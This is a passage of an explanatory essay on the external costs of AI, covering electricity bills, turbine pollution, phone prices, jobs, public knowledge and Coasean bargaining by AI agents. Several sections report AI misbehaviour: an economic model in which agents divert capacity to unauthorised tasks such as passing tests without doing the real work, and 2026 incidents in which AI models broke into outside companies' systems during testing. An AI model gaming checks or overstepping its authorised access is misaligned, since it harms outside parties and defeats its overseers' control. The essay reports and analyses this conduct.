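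The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 illustrates a different problem. US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the official investigation, an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased trading volume and made the program sell faster. An automatic five-second trading pause at the futures exchange stopped the fall in prices there.

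The crash shows that programs can follow their instructions and still amplify one another's effects faster than people can intervene. It is poor evidence about shared models, because the trading firms ran different programs and the selling program followed a fixed rule rather than a learned one. US authorities later alleged that a trader in London had contributed to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

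### Misused capacity and shared risk

In the cases so far, the AI systems mostly do what their operators ask. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy where they don't fully follow instructions and the failures add up to a risk for everyone. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

Each firm in the model produces with workers and AI capacity. An AI agent controls the capacity and splits it between a units of useful work and b units of an unauthorised task. A coding agent, for example, might spend computing time on passing tests without building the software its owner wants. The owner knows this may happen but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The agent maximises

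m × profit + ψ × ln(1 + b/b₀)

The second term is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. A larger ψ makes that task more attractive, and b₀ determines how quickly the reward tails off. The factor m is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep, which is below 1 because a common loss may destroy part of the economy's output. The chance of that loss is 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total capacity agents divert and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. As an example of harm to other firms, Pinter cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

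Market prices limit diversion. If all agents divert more, less AI capacity is left for useful work with firms' employees, so firms want fewer workers at the current wage. The wage falls until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour raises the profit from each remaining unit of useful capacity, so agents have more reason to return to useful work. With Pinter's illustrative values, halving useful capacity cuts output by 13% but raises the profit from one more unit by 74%. If the wage had stayed the same, the rise would have been 59%.

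The shared risk works in the opposite direction, because more diversion makes a common loss more likely and lowers m. Expected profit then counts for less in the agent's objective, while the reward for passing tests stays the same, so diversion becomes more attractive. If this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle at more than one level of diversion. Pinter's illustration, in which a common loss destroys 99% of output, has three such levels. The loss probabilities and output levels in the table are calculated from the model's formulas.

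| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss (no diversion = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99 |
| 35% | 83% | 92 |
| 87% | 99% | 66 |

At 3%, profits look fairly safe, so agents divert little, which keeps profits looking fairly safe. At 87%, the expectation of disaster makes useful work hardly worth doing. A small change in expectations would move the economy away from the middle outcome.

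### Why firms may buy too much AI, or too little

Owners in the model also choose how much AI capacity to install. Each anticipates its own agent's diversion but treats wages and the shared risk as given. When all owners expand together, they bid up wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The added diversion raises the chance of a loss that would reduce everyone's income, and this higher risk encourages still more diversion. In Pinter's one-sector example, owners install 1 unit of capacity, while about 0.86 would be best for society.

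A higher wage by itself only moves income from owners to workers. Here it also lowers welfare because it changes what the agents do, and owners have no contract that would prevent this. Greenwald and Stiglitz had identified this kind of exception to the rule that gains and losses from price changes cancel out.

With two sectors, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose consumers want a product that combines software with a device, and device makers install more AI and produce more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises. Useful software work then pays better, and agents in software firms divert less. In Pinter's numerical example, agents in one sector divert 61% of their capacity and agents in the other divert 0.25%. An extra unit of capacity in the low-diversion sector lowers total diversion by 0.021 units, and the market installs too little there, while an extra unit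 in the high-diversion sector raises total diversion by 0.634 units. The reversal depends on consumers needing the two goods together. If buyers can easily substitute one for the other, the price of software rises too little to offset higher wages, and the benefit disappears.

In the model, checking agents' work more carefully with hidden tests reduces diversion. But when all firms check more, useful production grows and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly undoes the improvement. Each owner ignores this effect on the others, so without a shared risk, firms would spend slightly too much on verification. With a shared risk, verification also makes a common loss less likely, and the overall effect of extra checking could be good or bad. Moving a little money from new AI capacity into verification does raise welfare, because it reduces diversion and risk without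 reducing useful output.

The size of these effects is unknown. Pinter chose values for the one-sector model by asking four language models to estimate them, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss and only one stable outcome. Shared risk raises diversion by at most 0.126 percentage points. These figures are not measurements, and the low diversion is largely an assumption supplied by the language models. Two of the 36 scenarios they proposed implied much higher chances of a common loss, about 68% and 83%. Pinter describes the exercise as exploratory and suggests estimating the model from data on how agents use their capacity.

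### Pressure to adopt and the loss of skill

People's ability to catch AI's mistakes may also depend on how much everyone uses it. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models workers who choose how much of their reasoning to hand to AI. This normally raises their output, but it also gives them less practice, so their unaided skill declines and they build up "cognitive debt", which is work they could not reproduce, check or correct themselves. The debt does them no harm until the AI fails or a task exceeds its abilities.

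Workers in the model face a penalty if they produce less than average. When some use more AI, the average rises, which pressures the others to use more too or risk falling behind. Greater AI use also makes a widespread failure more likely and leaves fewer people able to check AI's work, even though everyone benefits from that checking. Since individuals bear only part of this harm, they use more AI than is best for society.

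Calm periods make the problem worse because workers judge the risk from how often they have seen a crisis. Suppose they first estimate the chance of a crisis at 10%, and each calm period lowers their estimate by a tenth. After ten calm periods their estimate is 3.5%, while the true chance has risen with their dependence on AI.

This is a theory, and Meng labels the paper preliminary. It draws on experiments in which professionals wrote faster with AI and consultants did worse with it on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Those experiments measured immediate performance, not skill lost over years. Some of the instability also comes from the model's assumptions that cognitive debt grows faster than skills fade, and that AI quality has a fixed ceiling and declines as people rely on AI more. The assumption of declining quality does not match recent experience, because AI systems have improved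 rapidly while their use has spread. The pressure from competitors does not depend on that assumption, but the model cannot measure how strong the pressure is or how much skill people are losing.

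## How large are the costs that fall on outsiders today?

Pinter and Meng could not say how large the effects in their models are in practice. Researchers can look for other costs of AI in power bills, satellite images and payroll records. Some of the largest figures include pecuniary externalities, so they overstate the loss to society. They may also include costs that are not due to AI, since data centres also stream films and store email.

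### Electricity bills

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. In the United States, data centres accounted for half of the growth in electricity demand in 2025 (Paraskova, 2026, *Data centers drove half of U.S. power demand growth in 2025*). The IEA expects roughly the same share for the rest of the decade, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026).

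New electricity demand can raise or lower household bills. Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and has fixed costs of $600 million, or 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Generation adds 4 cents, so customers pay 10 cents. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year without needing new power lines. The fixed cost falls to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and even if generation rises to 4.5 cents because costlier plants have to run, everyone pays 9.5 cents. But if serving the data centre takes another $240 million a year in lines and plants, and all customers share that cost, the price rises to 11.5 cents.

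Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centres slightly lowered US electricity prices from 2015 to 2024. By their estimate, each 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%, which adds up to 6% for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. Companies may build where power is already cheap, so the researchers predicted each state's data centres from the length of highway planned there in 1947. This method works only if, after adjusting for population and GDP, the highway plan has no connection to power prices except through data centres, which is hard to prove. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities. The researchers warn that limits on supply could reverse the result.

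Supply is already tight in the region run by PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for all or parts of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds capacity auctions, which pay power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, 46% of the total. In the first half of 2026, this added cost made up $11.11 of the $114.50 price of a megawatt-hour of wholesale power. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 a month extra if its supplier passed on the full amount. The monitor's estimate leaves out any effect of data centres on energy or transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026).

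Much of this cost comes from forecast demand. Utility Dive reported that in the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres was for ones not yet built. The higher payments go to the owners of power plants, so a large part of what households lose is a transfer. New transmission lines are different because they use up steel, land and labour. If a data centre makes a line necessary and other people pay for it, they bear an externality in the full sense.

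The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, made that complaint to federal regulators in May 2026. PJM divides half the cost of its highest-voltage lines among its zones by their share of demand and half by predicted power flows. A zone with 8% of the region's demand therefore pays at least 4% of the cost of such a line, even if none of the power flows there. According to the office's *OPC complaint challenges PJM cost rules*, Maryland has been assigned $2 billion of the $22 billion in projects PJM advanced over three years, overwhelmingly to serve data centres. Households would pay an average of $345 over ten years, or about $2.90 a month. These figures come from one party to the dispute. A stronger grid can also help states that did not cause the need for it, so regulators would have to decide how much Maryland benefits.

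Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated what would happen if all 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas opened by 2030. Household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or between 1.28 and 2.26 cents more depending on the weather. About two-thirds of the increase comes from wholesale prices. If companies could build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase would shrink to 0.92 cents. Many announced projects never open, but in the simulation a quarter of the planned load still produced 60% of the wholesale effect.

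These results are consistent if demand's effect on prices depends on spare capacity. The IEA also concludes that demand lowers prices where plants and lines are partly idle and can raise them where the system is full. The evidence from 2015 to 2024 is therefore a poor guide to bills in PJM today.

### Water and air

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. The country's public water systems withdraw more than twice that amount in a day. Local shortages can still occur when the national total is small, and Faivre and Cen cite accounts of water pressure changes that interrupted supplies in communities with data centres.

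The evidence of local harm is much stronger for air pollution near Memphis, Tennessee, where SpaceXAI trains its chatbot Grok at the Colossus 2 data centre. The grid could not deliver enough power in time, so the company runs gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). Mississippi lets portable turbines run for up to a year without air permits, and by July 2026 its regulators had counted 69. Neighbours describe a constant drone that keeps their children awake. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing, and a judge has refused to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

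Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that harms the lungs. They compared the air within 5 km of the turbines with the air 10 to 20 km away, on the same days and hours in 2026 and the two years before. From April to July the difference grew by an amount equal to 49% of the earlier average near the site, the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the country. The increase became larger as turbines arrived, and it extended downwind. Two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it. About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines.

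Qiang and colleagues use a model to estimate 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they value at $49 million, with more than 80% of the deaths outside Mississippi. Using a newer study of how fine particles affect adults raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths a year. Neither estimate includes childhood asthma, ozone or the particles that the turbines emit directly.

Even the emissions are uncertain. Qiang and colleagues added up the expected emissions of each turbine and got 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimated 870 kg an hour from the plume, about 19 times the rate implied by the permit for the site's permanent turbines. Their method underestimated known emissions at seven power plants, so they multiplied the Southaven result by 1.78. Without that correction, it would still be more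 than twice the lower estimate. Records of gas deliveries to the site fit the lower estimate better. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher estimate implies about 18 deaths and nearly $200 million in damage a year.

SpaceXAI could afford to pay for this damage. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. Colossus 2 draws almost 1,000 megawatts, so $200 million would be about 2% of the site's annual revenue at that rate. Qiang and colleagues calculate that, over 30 years, catalytic equipment on new turbines would prevent about $1.50 of harm for every dollar it cost. If the turbines stayed at one site only temporarily, the equipment would cost more than the harm it prevented there.

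Results from one site do not carry over to another. University of Memphis researchers calculated that the turbines at Colossus 1, xAI's earlier Memphis data centre, would raise fine-particle pollution by about 1%, and they found no significant change in satellite data (*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*).

### The case that carbon matters more

Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* calls most local complaints overblown. It argues that water is plentiful, sensible policy can keep power prices down, and towns gain valuable tax revenue. It takes carbon dioxide more seriously because warming harms people everywhere, especially those in the tropics, who are unlikely to share in the profits.

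The available numbers support this ranking. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies roughly 175 million tonnes now. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $120 to $340, depending on how heavily one discounts harm to future generations. At those values, data centres' emissions do $21 billion to $60 billion of damage a year, hundreds of times the modelled damage at Southaven. AI is responsible for only part of that total. The IEA also thinks AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, 3% of the world's final consumption, if energy users adopt it widely.

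Data centres will produce only about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035, but that small share does not excuse the concentrated harm to people living beside the Southaven turbines. Slow Boring points out that a valuable new use of electricity raises the optimal level of emissions, just as the social optimum in the earlier example was 40 units rather than zero.

### Phones and computers

AI data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips. Long-term contracts and AI orders now take about half of memory makers' capacity, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), which reports a December forecast by the market research firm IDC. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost $586 in 2026, up 28.7%, and $682 in 2027. It expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027. It also expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026 and another 11.2% in 2027, when it expects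 the average PC to cost 15.7% more.

The rise in the average price overstates how much any given phone's price will rise, because cheap phones are disappearing. Models under $200 made up 42% of shipments in 2025, and IDC's forecast implies 19% in 2027, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). If those phones sell for $150 on average, the change in mix alone would lift the overall average from about $455 to $576, which is around half of the total rise. The loss of cheap phones still hurts people who cannot afford the others. IDC expects shipments to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa in 2027, compared with 3% in the United States.

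These figures are forecasts, and they have changed quickly. In February IDC expected the average price to rise only 14% in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (2026). Another firm, Counterpoint, expects about half as large a fall in shipments in 2027. The link to AI is fairly clear, but this is a pecuniary externality. Memory makers' revenue will grow four- to fivefold in 2026, so they gain much of what phone buyers lose.

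### Break-ins and software flaws

AI companies test how well their models can hack, and in 2026 some of those tests affected real companies. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their environment was real. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports a similar break-in, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reports three more.

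The developers confirmed that AI caused these incidents. They learned about their models, while the companies whose systems were broken into had to investigate and repair them. But the number of break-ins is a poor measure of the losses, and it includes only those that somebody noticed.

AI is also finding software flaws faster than people can fix them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, to about 1,400. Most of these flaws existed before AI found them, and the public benefits when a maintainer repairs one before an attacker uses it.

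Many of the maintainers who check and fix the software flaws that AI finds are volunteers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* cites a count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. False reports add to the maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports to the project were worthless AI output. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour or more. At a minimum of 1.5 person-hours per report, checking 4,866 reports would take one person about four years of full-time work, not counting the time to write fixes.

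### Shared knowledge

A programmer who asks a chatbot instead of a public forum gets a quick answer, but nobody else can read or correct it. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, the main forum for programmers, fell within six months of ChatGPT's release. It fell by 25% relative to Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less helpful at the time. This comparison is good evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall. The remaining posts did not get better ratings, so the lost posts were not mainly bad ones.

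Publishers lose readers in a similar way. In a Pew Research Center analysis of 900 Americans' web browsing, published in July 2025, users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions that need no click, so the gap probably overstates their effect. Wikipedia's human page views fell by about 8% in 2025, and the Wikimedia Foundation blamed both AI and social media.

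Crawlers, the programs that collect text for AI companies, add to the bills of the websites they download from. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it more than $5,000. After Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, its download traffic fell by 75%. AI also burdens the preprint server arXiv, which capped submissions in October 2026 after a surge in AI-assisted papers.

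Researchers have measured the fall in posts and visits, but they have mostly inferred the damage to knowledge. People who get an answer from a chatbot are often better off. Later readers can ask a chatbot too, but they lose out if nobody publishes the answers to new questions, because both people and models then have less to learn from. No one has convincingly estimated the size of that loss.

### Jobs

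The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in *Harms of AI* (2021) that firms may automate too much. Suppose a firm pays a worker $30 an hour, but the worker's time is worth only $22 in its next-best use, perhaps because better jobs are scarce. A machine can do the same work for $27. The firm saves $3 by replacing the worker, who loses $8, so society is $5 worse off. If the machine cost $20, the firm would save $10 and society would come out $2 ahead, although the worker would still lose $8. Excessive automation therefore comes from machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. Acemoglu acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms he described were imminent or substantial.

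Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas describe a further loss, which falls on other firms. In Faivre and Cen's summary of their argument, a company that lays off workers ignores the resulting fall in consumer demand. Suppose a firm replaces a $50,000 worker with an AI service that costs $30,000, and the worker then spends $40,000 less, spread evenly over ten local firms including the employer. The employer saves $20,000 and loses $4,000 in sales, while the other nine firms lose $36,000 between them.

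However, the AI company receives $30,000 of the $50,000, and the employer's owners keep the other $20,000. Total demand falls only if these recipients spend less of the money than the worker did, and the loss lasts only until the worker finds similar work. The argument is strongest if AI displaces many people at once, faster than the economy can create other jobs for them.

Evidence on employment is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied US payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that after ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, controlling for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records in *Large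 Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They found no effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

Both studies could be right, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting its current workers' hours or pay. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology could also explain some of the American decline. Both studies cover a period before the more capable AI agents of 2026, so they don't measure how those agents affect jobs. Even a proven fall in employment would not be enough to measure Acemoglu's externality, which also depends on what the displaced workers do next.

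### How firm the figures are

| Cost | Size | Basis | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide near Southaven | Up by about half | Measured | Very strong |
| Deaths from that pollution | About 4 to 18 a year | Modelled | Very strong |
| PJM capacity charges | $29.4 billion over four auctions | Modelled | Strong for data centres, less clear for AI alone |
| Climate damage | $21–60 billion a year | Modelled | AI causes only part |
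| Dearer phones | Average price up 50% from 2025 to 2027 | Forecast, and largely a transfer | Fairly strong |
| Break-ins during tests | At least eight companies or systems | Counted, but losses unknown | Certain |
| Less public question-answering | Stack Overflow activity down 25% | Measured | Strong |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Down 13% in exposed occupations | Measured | Disputed |
| Poorer shared knowledge, excessive automation and lost consumer demand | Unknown | Conjecture | Unproven |

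The dollar figures should not be added together, because some are losses to society and others mostly move money from one group to another.

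## Can the people affected settle matters among themselves?

Some of these costs might not need a government to fix them. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were free, the two sides of an externality would agree on the efficient amount of it, whichever side the law favoured. One of his cases, much like the dispute in Santa Monica, was a nineteenth-century English dispute between a confectioner with noisy machinery and a doctor who had built a consulting room next to it. Coase pointed out that preventing harm to one side harms the other, since silencing the machinery to help the doctor would hurt the confectioner.

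### A bargain with one neighbour

In the earlier example, the operator's private optimum is 60 units and its service does $20 of harm per unit. Suppose all the harm falls on one neighbour. If the law lets the operator run as much as it likes, it starts at 60 units. Cutting back to 40 would cost it $200 and save the neighbour $400, so both gain if the neighbour pays it, say, $300 to do so. If the law lets the neighbour forbid the service, the starting point is zero. Running 40 units is worth $1,600 to the operator and does $800 of harm, so the operator might pay $1,200 for permission. It would not pay for a 41st unit, which is worth less to it than the $20 of harm.

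| Starting right | Deal | Operator ends with | Neighbour ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator may run freely | Neighbour pays $300 for a cut from 60 units to 40 | $1,900 | −$1,100 |
| Neighbour may forbid the service | Operator pays $1,200 to run 40 units | $400 | $400 |

Society gains $800 either way, and no official has to measure the harm. But the neighbour is $1,500 better off in the second case. Economists call this argument the Coase theorem, although Coase stressed that real bargains have transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the bargain.

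### A hundred neighbours

If the same harm is spread over 100 neighbours, cutting back from 60 units to 40 saves each of them $4. If going to meetings and signing papers takes time worth $5 to each person, there will be no deal. Even if meetings took no time, the operator would want at least $200, so at least 50 neighbours would have to contribute, since none would pay more than $4. Everyone gets the quieter nights whether they pay or not, so each has a reason to free ride, leaving the others to pay.

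If the neighbours have the right to forbid the service, the problem becomes hold-outs instead of free riders. The operator needs all 100 neighbours to sign, and each would like to be among the last, when they can demand more. If 97 people sign for $10 each and the last three demand $300 each, the operator must pay $1,870, which is more than the $1,600 the service is worth.

Often nobody knows who holds the legal right. Until the courts decide whether Waymo's Santa Monica lots are a nuisance, neither side can be sure who would have to pay whom.

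Hidden information can prevent a worthwhile bargain even between two people. Suppose a night of charging is worth between $0 and $100 to an operator, and a neighbour would put up with it for some amount between $0 and $100. All values are equally likely, and each side knows only its own. The neighbour can gain by overstating the amount they would accept, and the operator by understating what the charging is worth. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal in such a case without an outside subsidy. With these numbers, even the best procedure misses every deal that would bring the two sides a combined gain of less than $25, which loses about 16% of the possible gains.

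### Selling other people's data

Consent works especially badly for personal data, because one person's data reveals facts about others. Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues analysed this in *Too Much Data* (2022). Suppose a platform will pay up to $10 for full knowledge of a user. Ann values her privacy at $5 and Bob values his at $9. They are so alike that data about either one reveals 80% of what the platform wants to know about the other. If Ann sells, Bob has only 20% of his privacy left to protect, so he will sell it for $1.80. If Bob sells, Ann will accept $1 for the same reason. The platform gets both people's data for $2.80, although they value their privacy at $14 in total. A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy.

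If Bob values his privacy at $30, he refuses to sell his data, but Ann still sells hers for $5. The platform gains $10 from knowing about Ann and $8 from what her data reveals about Bob. Ann loses $5 worth of privacy and Bob loses $24 worth, so society is $11 worse off, and Bob had no say in the sale. If bargaining were costless, as in Coase's argument, Bob would pay Ann to refuse, since her refusal is worth $24 to him and costs the platform only $18. But a real platform can learn about Bob from thousands of people like him, and he would have to pay them all. Acemoglu and his colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could remove what each person's data reveals about others before the platform receives it.

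Stronger protection for individuals can make the problem worse. The economist Kasy, in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance*, considers differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that one person's decision to share data has almost no consequences for that person. In his hypothetical example, employers want to avoid hiring people who will have to care for children or relatives. Job seekers would normally keep quiet about such plans, but under differential privacy each can answer safely. A program then combines many people's answers, Y, with publicly available features of those people, X, and estimates the coefficients β in

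predicted Y = X · β

An employer can apply β to any applicant, including one who never answered. If the features predict well, future parents lose interviews even though nobody has seen their answers. The job seekers would have done better if all had withheld their data, but none had a reason to. Kasy compares using differential privacy here to subsidising carbon emissions in order to compensate people for climate change.

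The same kind of learning can also help outsiders, as when some patients' records reveal how to treat others. Kasy concludes that the people whose data is at stake need democratic control over its use. A law against using such predictions in hiring would protect the job seekers too, but it would also be a collective decision rather than a private bargain.

### Letting AI agents do the bargaining

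Transaction costs are largely the cost of people's time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, point out that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. Obadia (2026), a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, starts from the premise that AI is already collapsing these costs.

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, applies the idea to externalities in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Everyone would have an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma could announce a fee for diesel trucks to enter their street. A delivery truck's agent would compare the fee with the cost of a detour, then pay or go another way. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents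 could drop the fee to zero, whereas a ban on traffic would treat essential and frivolous trips alike.

If agents cut the cost of taking part from $5 to five cents, the hundred neighbours could afford to negotiate. Agents could also sign conditional contracts, in which each neighbour pays $3 only if all the others do. That would deter free riding, because any refusal would cancel the deal, but a neighbour could also refuse to sign unless given a smaller share. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and naming one non-negotiable price for a factory's pollution. However quickly such a coalition formed, an agent that served its owner perfectly would leave whenever its owner could do better alone.

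Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with hold-outs. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single offer to the developer. Krier argues that homeowners do best by being honest, because exaggerating risks losing the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway. This depends on how the club sets that price. Suppose three homeowners would accept $5, $8 and $11, and a developer would pay up to $50 in total. If everyone receives the highest figure entered, the third homeowner can claim $15 and raise all three payments. If the developer names a price in advance, nobody gains by lying, but an offer of $10 each fails because the third homeowner refuses it, even though the deal is worth $26 more to the developer than the homeowners' combined minimum.

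George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone has a veto and private information, the chance of completing a worthwhile deal can fall toward zero as the group grows. Krier would therefore also tax people on the price they claim, so that someone who blocks a building by valuing their house at $10 million pays tax on $10 million. This discourages bluffing, but people who honestly value their homes that highly would pay the tax too. Homeowners would be unlikely to volunteer for it, so someone would have to impose it.

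### Loyal agents, unequal owners

Software can already bargain about as well as people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that update probabilities as they learn). In the study's 2026 version, which had 216 human participants, people and language models earned similar amounts. The Bayesian agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that others often rejected. If aggressive agents earn more, their owners have a reason to choose them. *AI Mediators* (2026) treats an agent's design as a strategic choice and argues that mediation should steer that choice toward social welfare.

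Owners also have to trust their agents. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that a shopper cannot see whether an agent found the best offer or promoted a sponsored product. The other party has to know that each agent represents a different real person, because otherwise one resident could pose as a hundred people and collect compensation for each. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes "proof of personhood", which uses biometrics or other methods to identify each individual, but notes that it would need widespread adoption.

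Even if bargaining were easy, unequal wealth could change the outcome as well as who pays. Suppose a poor tenant can spare only $5 a night for quiet but would want $50 to give it up, and charging at night is worth $20 to the operator. The noise continues if the operator starts with the right, because the tenant can't afford to buy quiet, but stops if the tenant starts with it, because the operator won't pay $50 for permission. In the earlier example, the starting right affected only the payments, but here it also determines whether the tenant can sleep. Krier acknowledges this and adds that people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Krier would start from the rights in existing law and leave changes to democratic politics, with public support so that poorer people have agents too.

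Krier also keeps a large role for the state. Courts would have to enforce the agents' contracts, and the law would have to forbid some things outright, because nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. The essay's case is strongest for everyday conflicts over traffic, parking or noise, where the rights are clear and the stakes are small. Agents may make bargaining worthwhile in many more of these conflicts.

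Some transaction costs are useful, though. A reader commenting on Krier's essay gives the example of job applications. AI makes it trivial to send customised résumés, so an application is no longer much of a sign that the applicant wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues likewise expect agents to cause congestion. The site arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, already has this problem. AI has made papers much easier to write, but volunteer moderators still have to check them.

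### Community rules and the arXiv cap

arXiv moderators' time is a commons shared by everyone who submits papers. Gault (2026) reports that, according to Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, a fairly small share of authors submits many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of that time. Better papers can then wait for days or weeks. The delayed authors can't bargain with the people delaying them because they don't know who those people are, so the alternative is a rule that applies to everyone.

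The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without either selling them off or handing them to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
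- Most people whom the rules affect can help change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
- In larger systems, small groups manage their own parts within bigger ones.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, on top of a 2024 limit of three under review at once. Moderators had previously restrained unusually prolific authors at their own discretion. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that AI has removed the practical limit on how many papers a person can write, and that the cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. According to The Insider, rejected papers count toward the cap, but a paper with several authors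 counts only for the one who uploads it. A team of five can therefore still submit ten papers a month by taking turns.

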